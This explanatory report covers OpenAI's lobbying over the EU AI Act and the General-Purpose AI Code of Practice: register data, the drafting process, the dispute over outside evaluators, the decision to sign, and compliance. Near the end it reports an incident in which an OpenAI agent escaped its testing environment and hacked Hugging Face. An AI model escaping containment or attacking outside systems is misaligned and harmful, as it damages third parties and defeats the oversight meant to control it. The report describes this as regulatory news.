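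OpenAI representatives met officials from Ireland's Department of Enterprise at an industry dinner in Galway in September 2024 and at a formal meeting in early October. The AI Act was by then in force, and national governments had to decide how to enforce it. The Currency, which obtained the records through a freedom-of-information request, reports that OpenAI wanted to make the case for its technology and find out how Ireland would enforce the Act. It names Lavet and Martin Signoux, whom it calls the company's policy lead for Europe.

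### The change of leadership in 2026

Gianella has since moved to a role in international strategy. In the German register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), dated 2 December 2025, still lists him among OpenAI's lobbyists, but its *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), dated 5 August 2026, does not. This suggests he left the European lobbying team between those dates.

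OpenAI's new head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa is Tom Duff Gordon, who is also a vice president. Shopifreaks' *Coinbase's VP of international policy Tom Duff Gordon is leaving* reported the move on 14 April 2026. Duff Gordon had run international policy at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for nearly four years, after more than eight years as a banker at Credit Suisse. A Coinbase spokesperson confirmed the move, according to TokenPost's *Tom Duff Gordon Leaves Coinbase to Join OpenAI*.

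People Matters' *OpenAI appoints Tom Duff Gordon to lead EMEA policy* quotes a LinkedIn post in which Duff Gordon wrote that "policy must keep pace with accelerating technology change" and that people should be "clear-eyed about the risks". The quoted passages do not mention the AI Act.

Eight days after that news, OpenAI announced Emmanuel Marill of Airbnb as its first managing director for the same region, based in Paris. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Poaches Airbnb Executive as First EMEA Managing Director* (2026) describes this as the top executive post for the region. Marill oversees operations there, while Duff Gordon leads policy.

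### What the lobby registers record

The German register is the most detailed public record of the team's size and cost. Gianella opened the entry in his own name on 12 April 2024, and it now belongs to OpenAI Ireland Ltd under the same number, R006620. The entry covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government.

| Year | Declared spending | Staff time (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
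| 2023 | €1 to €10,000 | 0.10 |
| 2024 | €10,001 to €20,000 | 0.20 |
| 2025 | €180,001 to €190,000 | 0.25 |

Only the 2023 figures cover the period when Germany was helping to block rules for foundation models. They amount to about five weeks of one person's work and no more than €10,000. Any influence OpenAI had on the German government that autumn did not come from a large declared operation in Berlin.

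Spending then rose at least ninefold between 2024 and 2025, although staff time hardly changed. Outside consultants may account for some of the increase. In its December 2025 entry, OpenAI declared that it represented its interests only by itself, but in its August 2026 entry it added that it also commissions others. The consultancy GC Germany had already listed OpenAI Ireland as a client in October 2025. According to the Bundestag's *Umsetzung des EU AI Acts (2024/1689) in nationale Gesetzgebung* (2025), the consultancy contacted members of parliament, their staff and ministry employees about Germany's implementation of the AI Act. The two OpenAI entries are snapshots, so the contract may have ended before December, and neither breaks down the spending. OpenAI declared no association fees for 2025, so they don't explain the increase.

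The 2026 entry lists six lobbyists, up from four: Duff Gordon, Lavet, Signoux, Guido Brinkel, Jakob Kucharzcyk and Rafaela Nicolazzi. It also lists OpenAI as a member of Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, and includes two goals, a "competitive" implementation of the Act and the creation of an AI safety institute by Germany.

These figures are a poor measure of access. Altman is not among the lobbyists in either the 2025 or the 2026 entry, but he met the German government five times in 2025, including a meeting with Chancellor Friedrich Merz on 24 September. This is according to a ministry's answer to Green members of parliament, reported in osna.fm's *Sam Altman Meets German Government Five Times Amid Digital Sovereignty Concerns*.

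Companies declare their lobbying of the EU institutions separately, in the EU Transparency Register. According to an analysis of the register reported by Euronews (2025), the ten biggest spenders in the technology industry declared a total of €49 million, up from €40 million two years earlier. Microsoft, OpenAI's investor, was one of the ten and had raised its budget by €2 million. OpenAI was not in the top ten, so its declared budget must have been below their average of €4.9 million, which is a very loose upper limit.

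## OpenAI and the Code of Practice

The AI Act sets out the duties of GPAI providers in general terms and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. This gave OpenAI a second text to try to influence after legislators had adopted the Act.

### What the Code contains

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters, all of which concern OpenAI. The transparency and copyright chapters help every provider of a GPAI model meet Article 53. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter sets out what a copyright policy should contain. The safety and security chapter is only for the few providers whose models pose systemic risk, and covers their duties under Article 55.

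Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet their duties under the Act either way. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which the Commission says means less paperwork and more legal certainty. They also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently.

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) explains that a company that does not sign the code must prove its own methods equally effective, which takes extensive work. The company can also expect more inspections, according to Euronews.

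The preamble to the Code's second draft states that following the Code would not be "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the signatories' advantage when it calls it a "presumption of conformity".

### Ten months of drafting

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to write the Code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They began in September 2024. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) came out in December, following 427 submissions to an opening consultation and 354 on the first draft. About 1,000 participants could comment over the whole process. A third draft followed in March 2025. The Commission published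 the final version on 10 July, after the Act's deadline of 2 May and 23 days before the duties began to apply.

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both monitor lobbying, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, a critical study of this process. The study drew on lobby papers and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous. It reported that the experts held separate workshops for model providers. Fifteen American companies, including OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported invitees.

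About 350 other organisations were limited to working-group meetings and crowded plenary sessions. They submitted questions in advance, voted for the ones they wanted answered, and could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said participants then heard that only minor changes were still possible.

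A Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had used "the same channels", Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The claim about channels is hard to accept, because Oliver and colleagues listed the provider workshops as a feature of the process in their second draft and said that the next draft would draw on feedback from them. There was a reasonable case for holding the workshops, since providers have to apply the Code and know best what is technically feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the two groups that the arrangement could count as a compromise, because the Act had not required officials to include civil society.

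The groups also argued that lobbying had weakened the text. Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical words, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that providers must assess to an optional list, and the third draft did so. The experts also relaxed the copyright rules, so that providers would make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about third-party datasets instead of carrying out due diligence on them. In March, Fortune (2025) had reported similar fears among lawmakers who helped shape the Act.

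These changes followed the companies' requests closely enough that the companies probably influenced them, but the lobby papers the groups quote came from Meta, Google and Microsoft. The study mentions OpenAI as an invitee. It is good evidence that OpenAI had privileged access, but it does not show what OpenAI asked for.

### Finding OpenAI's own requests

A confidential paper in the German Bundestag's lobby register does not fill that gap, because it does not name the companies behind it. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* objects to much of the second draft on behalf of a group of model providers, identified only as "the companies endorsing this letter". Google's German subsidiary filed it. The register's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025) records that Google sent the seven-page document to the digital ministry on 25 February 2025, and does not mention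 OpenAI.

OpenAI's entries in the Bundestag lobby register, *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2025) and *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2026), include no position papers. As a GPAI provider, OpenAI could have endorsed the joint paper, but neither the paper nor the register shows that it did.

Google and Microsoft probably sounded so alike because they were working from shared text. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes both companies' objections to having to "demonstrate proof of compliance" and to a reversal of the burden of proof in copyright law, and almost the same phrases appear in the joint paper.

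Minutes of a May 2025 meeting are better evidence of OpenAI's position. *US tech giants ask European Commission for 'simplest possible' AI code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that OpenAI, Amazon, IBM, Google, Meta and Microsoft met Werner Stengg, an official in the cabinet of EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen. The companies asked for a Code "as simple as possible", to avoid redundant reporting and unnecessary administration. They also wanted enough time to implement it after publication and warned that it should not go beyond the Act.

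OpenAI made these requests jointly and in general terms. The minutes, as Kroet reports them, do not include any specific measure that OpenAI wanted to remove. Industry associations were more specific that month in a joint statement published by EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet service providers. Their complaints included the mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments.

At the end of June, Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest version of the text. They do not say whether OpenAI was one of the companies.

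### Outside evaluators and a "red line"

The rules on outside evaluators were among the most contested, and the surviving drafts can show how far the model providers got what they wanted.

Someone who tests a model through an ordinary API sees only its answers. With white-box access, an evaluator can also examine the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Grey-box access falls between the two. Deeper access makes it easier to find dangerous capabilities that do not appear in normal use, but also creates more opportunities to steal the model.

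In their second draft, Oliver and colleagues asked three things of providers whose models pose systemic risk:

- They would work towards giving more evaluators, inside and outside the company, grey-box and white-box access, after weighing the benefits against the security costs.
- Before release, they would have outside assessors examine any systemic risk for which they could not show that the model was no more dangerous than models already on the EU market, or for which they lacked the expertise themselves.
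- After release, they would give outside assessors "secure and non-restrictive access" and let them publish their findings responsibly.

Draft performance indicators added deadlines. Assessors would normally get access to a released model within 30 days of asking and could publish 60 days after notifying the provider.

Some providers had feared that compulsory assessment would become a system of prior approval, while other participants had wanted mandatory testing of every model. The experts had already tried to compromise by limiting the duty to particular cases and letting a provider rely on its own assessment if it could not find a qualified assessor.

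The providers' joint paper called the access rules "a red line" and asked to limit outsiders to API-based methods and to leave publication of the results to the provider. It also wanted outside assessment to be optional, and encouraged only when a model might pose additional risk and the company lacked expertise. Either condition was enough in the draft, so the change would have spared any large developer with a competent safety team. The paper also overstated the draft's demands by describing grey-box and white-box access as a requirement, when the draft asked companies only to work towards it.

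Google was a little more accommodating in its two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. It opposed mandatory third-party risk assessments because they might expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks, but said it would prefer "independent testing".

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the performance indicators, along with the 30-day and 60-day targets. The final Code kept the main duty. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), providers must have independent outside evaluators assess a model for systemic risk unless they have shown the model to be comparably safe or cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must have "adequate access", which may include the model's internal activations, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and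 the version with the fewest safety restrictions.

The providers lost on their red line, since outside assessment is not optional and access can go well beyond an API. They did gain flexibility, because without numerical targets a company and an evaluator can disagree for a long time about what is "adequate".

### The announcement of 11 July 2025

One day after the Commission published the final text, OpenAI announced that it would sign. It was the second leading AI company to do so, after Mistral, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

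OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* set one condition for the company to sign the Code. The AI Board, which represents the member states, had to approve "the current version". This left OpenAI free to reconsider if governments demanded changes. The Board and the Commission approved the Code, and Euronews reported that OpenAI was among the first 26 signatories on 1 August.

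OpenAI presented signing as a continuation of what it already did. It said that the Code reflected its principles of transparency, accountability and safety, and that signing reinforced measures it had "pioneered". As examples, it gave:

- its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks, published in 2023 and updated in April 2025;
- the system cards it publishes with major models, which describe their abilities, limits and tested risks;
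- a public website with safety test results;
- a network of outside experts who try to make its models misbehave;
- its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

The claim is fair for much of the safety chapter and some of the transparency chapter, but not for copyright, which none of the examples address. Outside testing is a partial match at best. The Code's final text, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires an "independent external" evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. OpenAI did not say whether the experts in its network met that standard.

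OpenAI also called for compliance to be "as simple and streamlined as possible" for European start-ups and smaller businesses. Seven weeks earlier, it and five of the world's largest technology companies had asked for almost the same thing for providers that would sign the Code. Simpler rules may well help start-ups, but OpenAI also had its own interest in them.

Most of the announcement was about business. OpenAI launched a European version of "OpenAI for Countries", its programme for helping governments build AI infrastructure. It offered to help governments raise national start-up funds and to adapt ChatGPT to their needs. It had already expressed interest in joining consortia for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", and it was working with Estonia to bring ChatGPT to secondary schools. OpenAI also wrote that "too often in Europe, the limelight has been taken by regulation", and asked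 the EU to consider how regulation affected the supply of energy and training data. It cited its EU Economic Blueprint, an earlier set of policy proposals, to argue that AI could drive growth in Europe.

### What other companies decided

Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Google all signed the whole Code, though Google did so with evident reluctance. Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version was better than the first, but that the Act and the Code still risked slowing AI in Europe. It was particularly worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. OpenAI raised no comparable objections to the Code's contents when it announced its decision.

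Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission says xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the Act, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Rejects European Commission’s AI Code of Practice, Citing ‘Overreach’*. Meta had said in February, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati took this to suggest that decisions about signing had become detached from the Code's content.

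### Why OpenAI signed

OpenAI did not explain its decision in much detail, so its reasons can only be inferred. The Commission advertised legal certainty as the benefit of signing, and OpenAI had good reason to want it. Without the Code, it would have had to defend its own methods of compliance to a regulator that would soon be able to fine it. But Meta had the same offer and thought signing would make its legal position less certain.

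Signing probably required less new work from OpenAI than from a company starting from nothing, because OpenAI already had a safety framework and published test results. The requirements for independent evaluators, incident-reporting deadlines and copyright could still mean new work.

A softer text may also have helped. The German industry association Bitkom (2025) said the final Code was simpler and closer to the law than the first drafts, but CCIA Europe, whose members include Google and Meta, told Agence Europe that it was still "overly prescriptive" and that the copyright section had "worsened". OpenAI did not say that any change had persuaded it, and the rules on outside evaluators remained demanding. Still, the companies had leverage as long as they had not signed. One civil-society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give them "enough to get them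 to sign".

The commercial explanation has the most support in OpenAI's own statements. A company that wants to sell to governments and help build their data centres benefits from looking cooperative, and OpenAI announced its plan to sign the code in the same post as its plans for that business. Nothing in the post suggests that any government made a partnership conditional on signing. Most plausibly, legal certainty and a manageable cost made signing sensible, while the sales campaign gave OpenAI a reason to sign early and publicize it.

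### Compliance since August 2025

OpenAI released its main public document under the Code, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, almost ten months after its duties began. The document summarises OpenAI's safety and security framework under the Code and also serves as its framework under a Californian law on frontier AI. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, as well as security and incident response. At the time, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

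The delay does not prove a breach. The Code requires companies to publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and OpenAI may have given the AI Office a full framework much earlier.

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI published a compliance statement, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). OpenAI said it had contributed to and endorsed both the GPAI Code and a second code, on the transparency of AI-generated content, which concerns the kind of disclosure duties it had preferred to a high-risk label in 2022. It said it was attaching information about origin to images, along with watermarks that can survive if that information is lost, and was extending this to audio. For text, it promised only to expand these measures as standards and tools matured, although the Act's marking duty also covers text.

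OpenAI did not mention the Digital Omnibus in the statement, although the amending law had taken effect four days earlier. It asked for "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" rules, which both supporters and opponents of the delay could endorse.

An independent study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The study was published before OpenAI's new framework and did not test compliance with the Code. Still, the low scores across the industry make OpenAI's claim that the Code matched its existing practice less reassuring.

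The AI Office sent GPAI providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitored the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), connected these requests with two incidents that summer. In OpenAI's case, an AI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Office had found the documents both companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient.

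OpenAI had also filed a serious incident report with the Commission. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the company may not have been obliged to do so. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents at all, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, so hacking a software platform does not obviously qualify.

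The Code is clearer than the Act about the duty to report. Its signatories commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was involved, and the commitment covers "the entire model lifecycle". By signing, OpenAI may have accepted a reporting duty that it could have contested under the Act alone.

A request for information is an early step and does not mean the Commission has found that OpenAI broke the rules. On 24 November, Uuk (2026) still described the matter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* as the Commission questioning the two companies.
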